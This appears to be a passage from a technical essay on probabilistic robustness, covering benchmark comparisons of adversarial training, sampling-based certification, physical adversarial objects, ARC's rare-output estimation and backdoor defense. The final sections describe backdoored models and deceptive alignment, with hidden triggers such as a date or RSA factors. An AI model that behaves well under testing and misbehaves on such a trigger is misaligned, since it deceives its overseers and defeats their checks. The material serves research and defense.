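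Robey and colleagues also proved that tolerating a few bad changes can greatly reduce the extra error that comes from requiring robustness. They studied a linear classifier that separates two classes of data, each a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the extra error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, but it doesn't vanish if the classifier must withstand every change. The results differ because a random change in many dimensions moves the input very little in any one direction. For example, a small color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. For changes of length up to $\varepsilon$, a flat boundary has to be only about $0.04\varepsilon$ away for the picture to keep its label under 99% of them, but $\varepsilon$ away for it to keep its label under all of them.

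### Results for 229 networks

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these training methods. It covers 229 networks trained with 13 methods on seven image datasets. One set of results is for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and may change by at most 0.03, either at random or as an attacker chooses.

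The attack calculates how each number affects the network's loss, moves every number slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats this 20 times without leaving the allowed range. Adversarial training runs a similar attack on every training picture and trains the network on the altered pictures.

| Training method | No change | Random noise, pictures right at first | Random noise, all pictures | 20-step attack, all pictures |
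|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 0.05% |
| Worst random changes (Robey and colleagues) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 88.7% | 33.45% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 49.46% |

*PRBench* counts only pictures that the network gets right without noise when it measures probabilistic robustness. The column for all pictures multiplies that figure by the accuracy without any change. (This ignores the occasional picture that noise happens to correct.)

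Random noise makes the standard network misclassify 2.4% of the pictures it had classified correctly, while an attack of the same size makes it misclassify all of them. Training on uniform noise removes more than half of the errors caused by noise but gives almost no protection against the attack.

The attack figures are upper limits on adversarial robustness, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The network trained by Robey and colleagues' method got 33.45% of pictures right under the 20-step attack, but 0.0% under Carlini and Wagner's, another standard attack. The adversarially trained network got 49.18% right under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 46.34% under a combination of several attacks.

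The stricter count shows how much the failure rate rises if an adversary may pick the starting picture, even from the same test set. For the standard network, 95.04% of the pictures it had right survive at least 90% of random changes, 93.48% survive at least 95%, and 89.82% survive at least 99%. Even if each of these pictures fails as often as its group allows, together they account for only about half of the 2.36% average failure rate, so the remaining 5% of pictures must fail on at least 22% of random changes on average. An adversary who picks one of the worst pictures can raise the failure rate from about 2% to more than 22%.

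Adversarial training doesn't remove this gap. The adversarially trained network's average failure rate is only 0.37%, but nearly 1% of the pictures it originally classified correctly fail on more than a tenth of random changes.

### Does noise need its own training method?

All the adversarial training methods in the comparison improved both probabilistic robustness and resistance to attacks, and they usually beat the methods designed for noise. *PRBench* therefore proposes, as a "bold hypothesis", that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for noise. It adds that the hypothesis isn't meant to make such methods obsolete, and that adversarial training still needs better accuracy on unchanged pictures.

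Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unchanged pictures, which is a serious objection to it. Out of 10,000 test pictures, the standard network mislabels 515 and the adversarially trained one 1,617. Noise at this radius harms the standard network far too little to close that gap. Over all pictures, the standard network is right 92.6% of the time under noise and the adversarially trained one 83.5%. The adversarially trained network does better under noise only if we exclude the pictures each network mislabels without noise.

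Leaving out pictures that the network gets wrong even without noise makes sense for measuring how many errors the noise adds. *PRBench* argues that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But a user who needs correct labels cares about every picture, and counting them all changes the ranking.

The choice of which pictures to count also explains much of a disagreement between the two groups. Robey and colleagues counted all test pictures and reported that 88.55% survived at least 99% of random changes with their method, against 82.32% with adversarial training. *PRBench* reports the opposite order, with 92.56% for their method and 98.01% for adversarial training. Converted to all pictures, its figures become about 83.2% and 82.2%. Adversarial training then scores nearly the same in both studies, while Robey and colleagues' method scores lower in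 *PRBench*, largely because its accuracy without noise was about four points lower there.

Plain noise training does best in the rerun, classifying about 89.4% of all pictures correctly. Robey and colleagues, however, found that it barely improved on standard training, with 79.19% against 79.17%. In both studies, adversarial training isn't the best choice for small noise when all pictures are counted, but the results differ on which method is best.

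Adversarial training looks better when the test noise is larger than the changes used in training. Under uniform noise with a radius of 0.12, four times the radius used in training, the standard ResNet-18 gets about 45% of all pictures right, the one trained on uniform noise 66%, and the adversarially trained one 80%. A network trained on Gaussian noise also gets 80% right, but under Gaussian test noise at the same setting it gets 66%, compared with 77% for the adversarially trained network.

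A larger network may not need adversarial training to withstand random noise. *PRBench* also tested ViT-Large, which has 307 million weights, compared with ResNet-18's 11.7 million, and had already been trained on other pictures. With standard training, it gets about 87% of all pictures right under uniform noise of radius 0.12, slightly more than the 86% it reaches with adversarial training. Adversarial training still helps against the 20-step attack, where it raises the share of pictures the network gets right from 0.67% to 45.24%.

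Robustness from adversarial training also carries over less well to new pictures than robustness from training on uniform noise. For ResNet-18, probabilistic robustness was 11.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures after adversarial training, and 4.8 points lower after training on uniform noise. These gaps must refer to all pictures, because a score of 99.63% can be at most 0.37 points lower than another score.

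Some methods reduce the drop in accuracy. *PRBench* introduces a variant that looks for changes that move the network's predicted probabilities as far as possible from those for the unchanged picture, instead of changes that maximize the loss. This raises accuracy without noise to 87.55%, with 48.43% under attack. AT-PR, a 2025 method, runs several attacks on each picture and trains on the harmful change that lies deepest inside a region of errors, because removing a large region should help more against noise than removing a tiny one. It reaches 86.35% without noise and 46.53% under attack, but each pass through the training set takes 160 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary adversarial training and 3 for training on uniform noise.

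### A training method from 2026

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower limit on probabilistic robustness. They express it through a divergence between two distributions, one concentrated near the original picture and the other concentrated on errors. Written out, the limit becomes much simpler. The loss $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. Whenever the network picks a wrong label, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$. For a picture $x$ and a random change $\delta$, the average loss must then satisfy

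$$\Pr_{\delta}[\text{wrong label}] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[\ell(x+\delta)]}{\ln 2}.$$

Improving this limit means lowering the average loss under noise, which is what plain noise training already does.

The practical algorithm is closer to adversarial training. It follows the direction that increases the loss, as an attack does, but adds fresh noise at every step, so it samples a variety of harmful changes and doesn't always find the worst. It then weights each change in proportion to $e^{-\beta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss, so changes with a higher loss count less. With the example value $\beta = 0.001$, raising the loss by 10 lowers the weight by only 1%.

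For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method is slightly more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under moderate noise, with 95.53% against 95.26% at radius 0.1. The gain is larger at radius 0.2, with 80.62% against 77.03%. Accuracy without noise hardly changes, but accuracy under attack drops from 45.80% to 32.53%. The paper attributes part of the gain under noise to the weights, but they are so nearly equal that they seem unlikely to matter much. Differences between training runs may explain that part of the gain.

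Its main comparison includes standard training and seven other methods, but not plain noise training or the method of Robey and colleagues. The results therefore can't show whether an adversarial method helps a network that faces only noise.

### Certifying a rare failure

To certify that noise rarely causes an error, we can run the network on many noisy copies of a picture. If each copy fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent copies all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. Suppose we want to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million, as for the dosing network. We need enough copies that a network with $p = 10^{-6}$ would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

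$$(1 - 10^{-6})^N \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}.$$

The number of copies needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so a rate of one in a billion takes three billion copies. Raising the confidence level increases the number much less. At a failure rate of one in a million, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 6.9 million copies instead of 3 million.

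To pass the test reliably, a network must be considerably better than the limit. If the true failure rate is one in a million, three million copies will contain at least one failure 95% of the time. Even at a true rate of one in ten million, the network has about a one in four chance of failing the test. If we decide in advance to allow one failure, the test needs 4.7 million copies.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, give a general rule that asks for

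$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 1\right)$$

copies to show that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, with a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. For one in a million at 95% confidence, that is about 8 million. The direct calculation needs fewer because it uses only the fact that no copy failed. Neither number depends on the size of the network or the type of noise.

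Ordinary robustness tests use far fewer copies. *PRBench* tests 100 randomly changed copies of each picture, and even if none causes an error, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A picture that fails on 3% of copies has about a one in five chance of being counted as surviving at least 99% of them. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) report that estimates for a single picture need around 10,000 copies to become stable, even on small image networks.

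Testing three million changed copies of one picture certifies only that picture. Doing the same for each of 10,000 test pictures takes 30 billion runs, or about five weeks at 10,000 runs a second. We could instead draw three million different pictures and change each once. That would certify the average failure rate, but it could miss a rare picture that fails every time.

Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by replacing the network near a picture with a linear approximation. With two labels, this makes the boundary flat, so the probability of a correct answer is $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, where $r$ is the distance to the boundary. For $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the failure rate is about 3 in 10 million, so sampling would take millions of copies to find one failure. With more labels, the calculation must avoid counting a change twice if it crosses two boundaries. The method is fast enough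 to find the most vulnerable pictures in a large collection. It gives an estimate rather than a certificate because the real boundary may curve toward the picture.

In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) obtain a certificate without sampling. They find a linear function that, for every allowed change, provably stays below the margin by which the right label beats a wrong one. The probability that this function is positive under noise is easy to bound, and the right label must beat the wrong one at least that often. Requiring success with probability 99.99% instead of certainty let them certify changes up to 78.9% larger on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on large ones.

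However, the linear function must still stay below the margin for the worst change, which makes the result pessimistic, especially for deep networks. By sampling, Anderson and Sojoudi certified noise with a radius 7 to 44 times as large at the same failure rate, on a set of networks that recognize handwritten digits, but with a one in 100,000 chance that a certificate is wrong.

Each of these certificates starts from a given picture. A smoothed guarantee would need a certificate for every picture the adversary may choose. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color picture could only be 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{925}$ possible pictures.

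## Do real attackers and searching systems stay within the model?

A smoothed guarantee assumes that random noise changes the input after the adversary picks it. Whether this holds for a real attacker, or for a program that searches for inputs or actions, depends on what information the attacker or program has before its last move.

### Who moves last

Suppose a sorting center photographs parcels, and a classifier reads the destination from each photograph. One sender finds a label that the classifier misreads only from one exact angle and in one light. The sender can't control how the parcel lies on the belt, so the trick almost never works. A more careful sender tests labels in many simulated photographs and picks one that the classifier misreads from most angles, so the label works without any control over the belt. A hacker with access to the camera's computer can do better than both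 by altering each photograph after the camera takes it.

The smoothed model includes both senders, because it takes the maximum over all base inputs. A valid smoothed guarantee would therefore protect the sorting center from the careful sender. Tests on ordinary parcels would not provide this protection, since they only measure how often chance alone causes an error. The hacker is outside the model because he or she acts after the random noise is added.

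A search program can end up in the hacker's position without breaking into anything. Suppose it rates 1,000 equally good plans, each rating has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the program picks the plan with the highest rating. That rating is too high by about $3.2\sigma$ on average, because picking the highest rating favors large positive errors. A second, independent rating of the same plan would have no such bias, because the program would have picked the plan before the new error was drawn.

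### Objects that fool a classifier from most angles

Early evidence suggested that natural variation protects classifiers. Attackers could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly, but the attack usually failed when someone photographed the altered picture from another angle or in different light. The classifier's errors seemed isolated, like the slow runs on large Klee-Minty cubes.

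Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that some failures persist despite this variation. They searched for surface patterns with the highest average success over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. The adversary in a smoothed guarantee likewise chooses the base input that maximizes an average over random perturbations. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with these patterns and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier had correctly recognized prints without the altered patterns, but it classified the altered turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and as a turtle in two. It classified the altered baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong object in 31, and correctly in ten.

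The percentages describe an old classifier, from 2015, but they show that a classifier can have a low error rate on ordinary objects from random viewpoints and still have an error rate of nearly 100% on an object that someone has designed. Random variation did make the attack harder, since a wider range of viewpoints generally required a larger change to the object's surface. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits this work with starting a line of research on attacks that work in the physical world. Later studies such as *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021) examined whether altered objects also fool classifiers when a different program draws the scene.

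### What an attacker gains by seeing the noise

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture when $\sigma = 0.1$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that most of the other copies must then be very close to an error, assuming the noise doesn't change the correct label.

The proof uses a classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take any set that contains a share $\mu$ of a Gaussian cloud, and add every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the set. The set that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space with share $\mu$ begins at a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the center of the cloud. (The minus sign makes this positive, because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for $\mu$ below one half.) Moving the boundary $\varepsilon$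 closer to the center raises the share to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

Every other set grows at least as much, so for any classifier, at least this share of the noisy copies lies within $\varepsilon$ of an error. The expression reaches one half at $\varepsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is $0.1 \times 2.33$, or about 0.23, so at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the noise moves it by about $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$, which is about 170 times that distance.

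The same expression appeared in the guarantee for randomized smoothing, where it limited how much an attacker could gain by shifting the picture before the noise was added. If the error rate starts at 1%, an attacker who shifts the picture by 0.23 before the noise is added can raise the rate to at most 50%, while one who sees the noisy copy first and then shifts it by 0.23 can raise it to at least 50%. For a shift of 0.47, both bounds are 99%. The two attackers do equally well if the errors form a half-space, because the best direction is then the same for every noisy copy. If the errors are scattered in many small regions, seeing the noise first can help a lot.

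The distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as errors become rarer. At an error rate of one in a million, at least half of the copies are still within 0.48 of an error. To keep half of them more than 1 away, the classifier would have to err on fewer than about one copy in $10^{23}$. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves limits on robustness that come only from the geometry of the problem and apply even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary test inputs.

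The inequality concerns noisy copies, so it doesn't give the distance from the original picture to the nearest error. To estimate that distance, Ford and his coauthors ran attacks on several networks and compared the results with the distances expected for a flat boundary. The two were close for most pictures. In one example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made a classifier label 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.25, and an attack found one at 0.19. When any wrong label counted as an error, an attack found one at 0.024. The network that deviated most from the prediction was adversarially trained, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

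### Why random tests miss nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) seem at first to have found the opposite in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They attacked a standard ImageNet classifier and succeeded on 94.2% of the pictures it had labeled correctly. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures, up to ten times the length of the successful attack. For 97.5% of the pictures, none of the changes led to a wrong label.

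They explain this with a flat boundary at a distance $\varepsilon$ from a picture that consists of $n$ numbers. A random change drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ crosses the boundary with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For $n = 150{,}528$ and $\delta = 10\varepsilon$, this is about $10^{-329}$, because a random change hardly moves the picture toward the boundary.

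The results agree with those of Ford and colleagues once we compare the amounts of noise. If the boundary is flat, noise has to be about 170 times as long as the shortest attack to cause errors in 1% of noisy copies of such a picture. Noise ten times as long as the attack is far too weak to cause that many errors, so a tester who stops there will conclude that the classifier is stable.

The flat boundary is only a rough model, though. In a typical pair of CIFAR-10 categories, random changes ten times as long as the attack caused at least one error in 41% of the vulnerable pictures. The formula gives a probability of about one in ten million per change, so 2,000 changes should almost never have caused an error. One likely reason for the difference is that the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error because it searched in a single direction. The real boundaries are also curved,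 whereas the model assumes they are flat.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that defenses based on random noise would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with $n$. This holds for finding a nearby error with noise of fixed length, but randomized smoothing doesn't depend on finding one. It certifies the vote among noisy copies of the input rather than the original classifier, and the length of its noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

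Like *PRBench*, Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise during training did little against attacks, and in their experiments on CIFAR-10 it also greatly reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate gain in robustness, but a network they trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ labeled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly and only 77.5% of new, noisy test pictures.

They did find noise useful for checking proposed defenses. Several published defenses had seemed to work only because they disrupted the attack programs used to test them. None of these defenses made the classifier more accurate under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have cast doubt on them.

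### Random changes to text

A language model, such as a chatbot, is a program that continues a text. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so any noise has to be discrete, such as random typos or synonyms. Suppose we replace each word of a 20-word request with a synonym independently with probability 0.1. The request then stays unchanged only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time, so a trick that depends on precise wording would usually fail. But a request with a harmful meaning remains harmful when reworded, much as the turtle's pattern worked from other angles.

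Usually there is no noise. The user decides exactly which characters the model receives, unless the company running the model deliberately changes them.

A density cap doesn't fit deliberate requests much better, because it depends on a reference distribution. If the reference is 20 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular request has probability $10^{-94}$. Even with the synonym noise, the adversary can produce its chosen request 12% of the time, so $K$ would have to be about $10^{93}$.

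Records of past conversations make a more sensible reference distribution. Suppose one conversation in a million asked for help with a certain crime. With $K = 100$, at most one future conversation in 10,000 may do so. That could be a reasonable assumption about all users together, and the company could check it from time to time, but it isn't reasonable for a single determined user, who may ask for the same thing in every conversation. If the user invents a kind of request that never appears in the records, no finite $K$ is large enough.

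The model's answers also involve chance, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety tests usually focus on which inputs cause harm and neglect this randomness. When people query a model billions of times a day, even very rare answers will occur. A user can exploit this by asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only the answer they want, which means they see the result of chance before acting on it.

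### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a different way to choose a reference distribution. Companies often employ a red team, a group of people who try to make a system misbehave. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs, then estimating how likely it is to find a catastrophic failure, even if it has never found one. The red team's inputs are closer to deliberate misuse than random text is, but ARC acknowledges that users may search with more resources than the red team had.

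ARC is mainly interested in estimating probabilities too small to measure by random testing. Such estimates would matter for smoothed failure limits, because a very small $p$ can offset a very large $K$. With $K = 10^9$, a failure rate of one in a thousand requires $p \le 10^{-12}$, which is far too small for ordinary tests to measure.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a small experiment on this problem, using language models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. Each model received random tokens and always gave its highest-scoring next token. The task was to estimate how often the model would give a certain target token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including random English words, hexadecimal digits and pieces of computer code, with every token drawn independently. The true probabilities, measured separately with far more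 runs, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use about 65,000 runs, so in plain random testing even the most common target would appear less than once on average.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution under which the target is more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as common, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The simpler version adjusts the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's score. The other version takes a random walk through complete inputs and favors those on which the target scores highly, so it can also account for combinations of tokens.

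The remaining two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from the numbers inside it, so they work even if no run produces the target. One splits the numbers in the last layer into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial samples. The other, meant only as a baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

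Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The version that adjusts tokens separately was better on the smaller models, and the random walk was better on the larger ones. Of the extrapolation methods, recombining the two parts beat the bell curve, which was barely better than always giving the same well-chosen answer.

ARC nevertheless prefers extrapolation in the long run, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function with $2^{256}$ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the function as random immediately suggests that the probability of that output is $2^{-256}$.

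In 2026, ARC got a result of the kind it wants in a much simpler setting. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a network with random weights and Gaussian inputs without running the network. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than one from random samples. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and its average output is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare failure.

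### Doubts about the estimates

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* shows how such an estimate might work. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 features of a network to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$.

*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, questions whether anyone could know that rare properties of inputs are independent. Its example is a model that misbehaves only when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 test messages. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three would be $8 \times 10^{-12}$, but if the same people write messages with all three, it could be as high as two in 10,000. The probability depends on the people who write the messages,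 so it can't be determined by studying the network.

The essay also describes a trigger that no practical test distribution covers. A model could behave well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them. As long as nobody has factored the number, testers can't include its factors on purpose, and a random guess would be right with a probability of about $10^{-308}$. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would then be too small to act on. But the factors could appear in a real input one day, and an attacker who knew them could present the trigger at will.

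A simpler mismatch between tests and use can have the same effect. *Where did D go* describes a hypothetical test platform whose sensors report three significant figures, while the finished product's sensors report four. A failure that depends on the fourth figure has probability zero in the tests. ARC's overall plan includes a search for the input distributions most likely to cause a catastrophe, but the essay objects that ARC's mathematical results so far all fix the distribution in advance.

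The former ARC researcher's most serious doubt is whether the estimates will ever work for realistic systems. In the comparison on small language models, importance sampling did better than ARC's approach, although according to a comment in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, these first experiments aren't conclusive. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who has returned to ARC replies that by 2026 ARC had clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of the earlier questions. Those answers should make the approach easier to judge, but the published results are still far from estimating rare failures of a large trained model.

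### Backdoors with a random trigger

ARC has also studied attackers who alter the system itself. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost normally otherwise. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze the following game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
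2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks an altered function $f^*$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

Here the attacker acts after the random step, as a monotone adversary does, and a rule limits what it may change. The defender can win only because the attacker must commit to $f$ before the trigger is drawn at random.

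To see why, suppose every allowed function returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing $f$, it could pick the $f$ that returns 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, it would see a function that returns 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input on which that function almost certainly returns 0, so it could only guess which case it was in. In the actual game, the attacker chooses $f$ before the trigger is drawn at random, so $f$ almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger. The attacker must then choose the $f^*$ that returns 1 on the trigger, and the defender wins by flagging any input on which the function it receives returns 1.

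With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the allowed functions. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small random sample of examples labeled by the given function, then takes a majority vote among the learned functions. It raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function on the given input. Each sample has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, few enough that it usually contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. With $d = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each sample has 200,000 examples, and the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the same calculation doesn't guarantee that the defender does better than guessing.

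Learning can take far too long, but the defender can sometimes do without it. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, each answered by one of the input's bits, until it reaches an end point with an answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, the trees have at most 1,000 end points, and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. If the trigger passes through $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the altered one, the trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all of those questions. Such inputs make up a share of at least $2^{-(a+b)}$, which must not exceed $10^{-12}$, so $a + b$ is at least 40. A random input passes through 20 or more questions in the original tree with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. Because the attacker received a random trigger, it almost certainly passes through fewer than 20 questions in the original tree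 and therefore more than 20 in the altered one. The defender can flag any input that passes through 20 or more questions and win at least 99.9% of the time.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defense exists for programs in general. Christiano and colleagues show how to scramble a program so that no efficient defender can detect a change to its answer on a single input, even if the defender has the full code and the trigger. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce their exact construction, but trained neural networks are also hard to interpret.

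The main doubt about the positive results is their assumption that the trigger is random. ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and then badly when it detects that training is over. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that such a trigger would come from the system's own reasoning, not from a random draw. Learning new functions from the system's behavior could also reproduce the problem instead of exposing it.

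Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a program reaches its answer, as the path length does for trees. But they also give a formula that has a backdoor on a single input even though every step looks ordinary, so checking the steps one by one would miss the backdoor. Giving the defender more information might also help. In the scrambled construction, the attacker's secret key would reveal the trigger, and for a trained network, the records of its training might help in a similar way.
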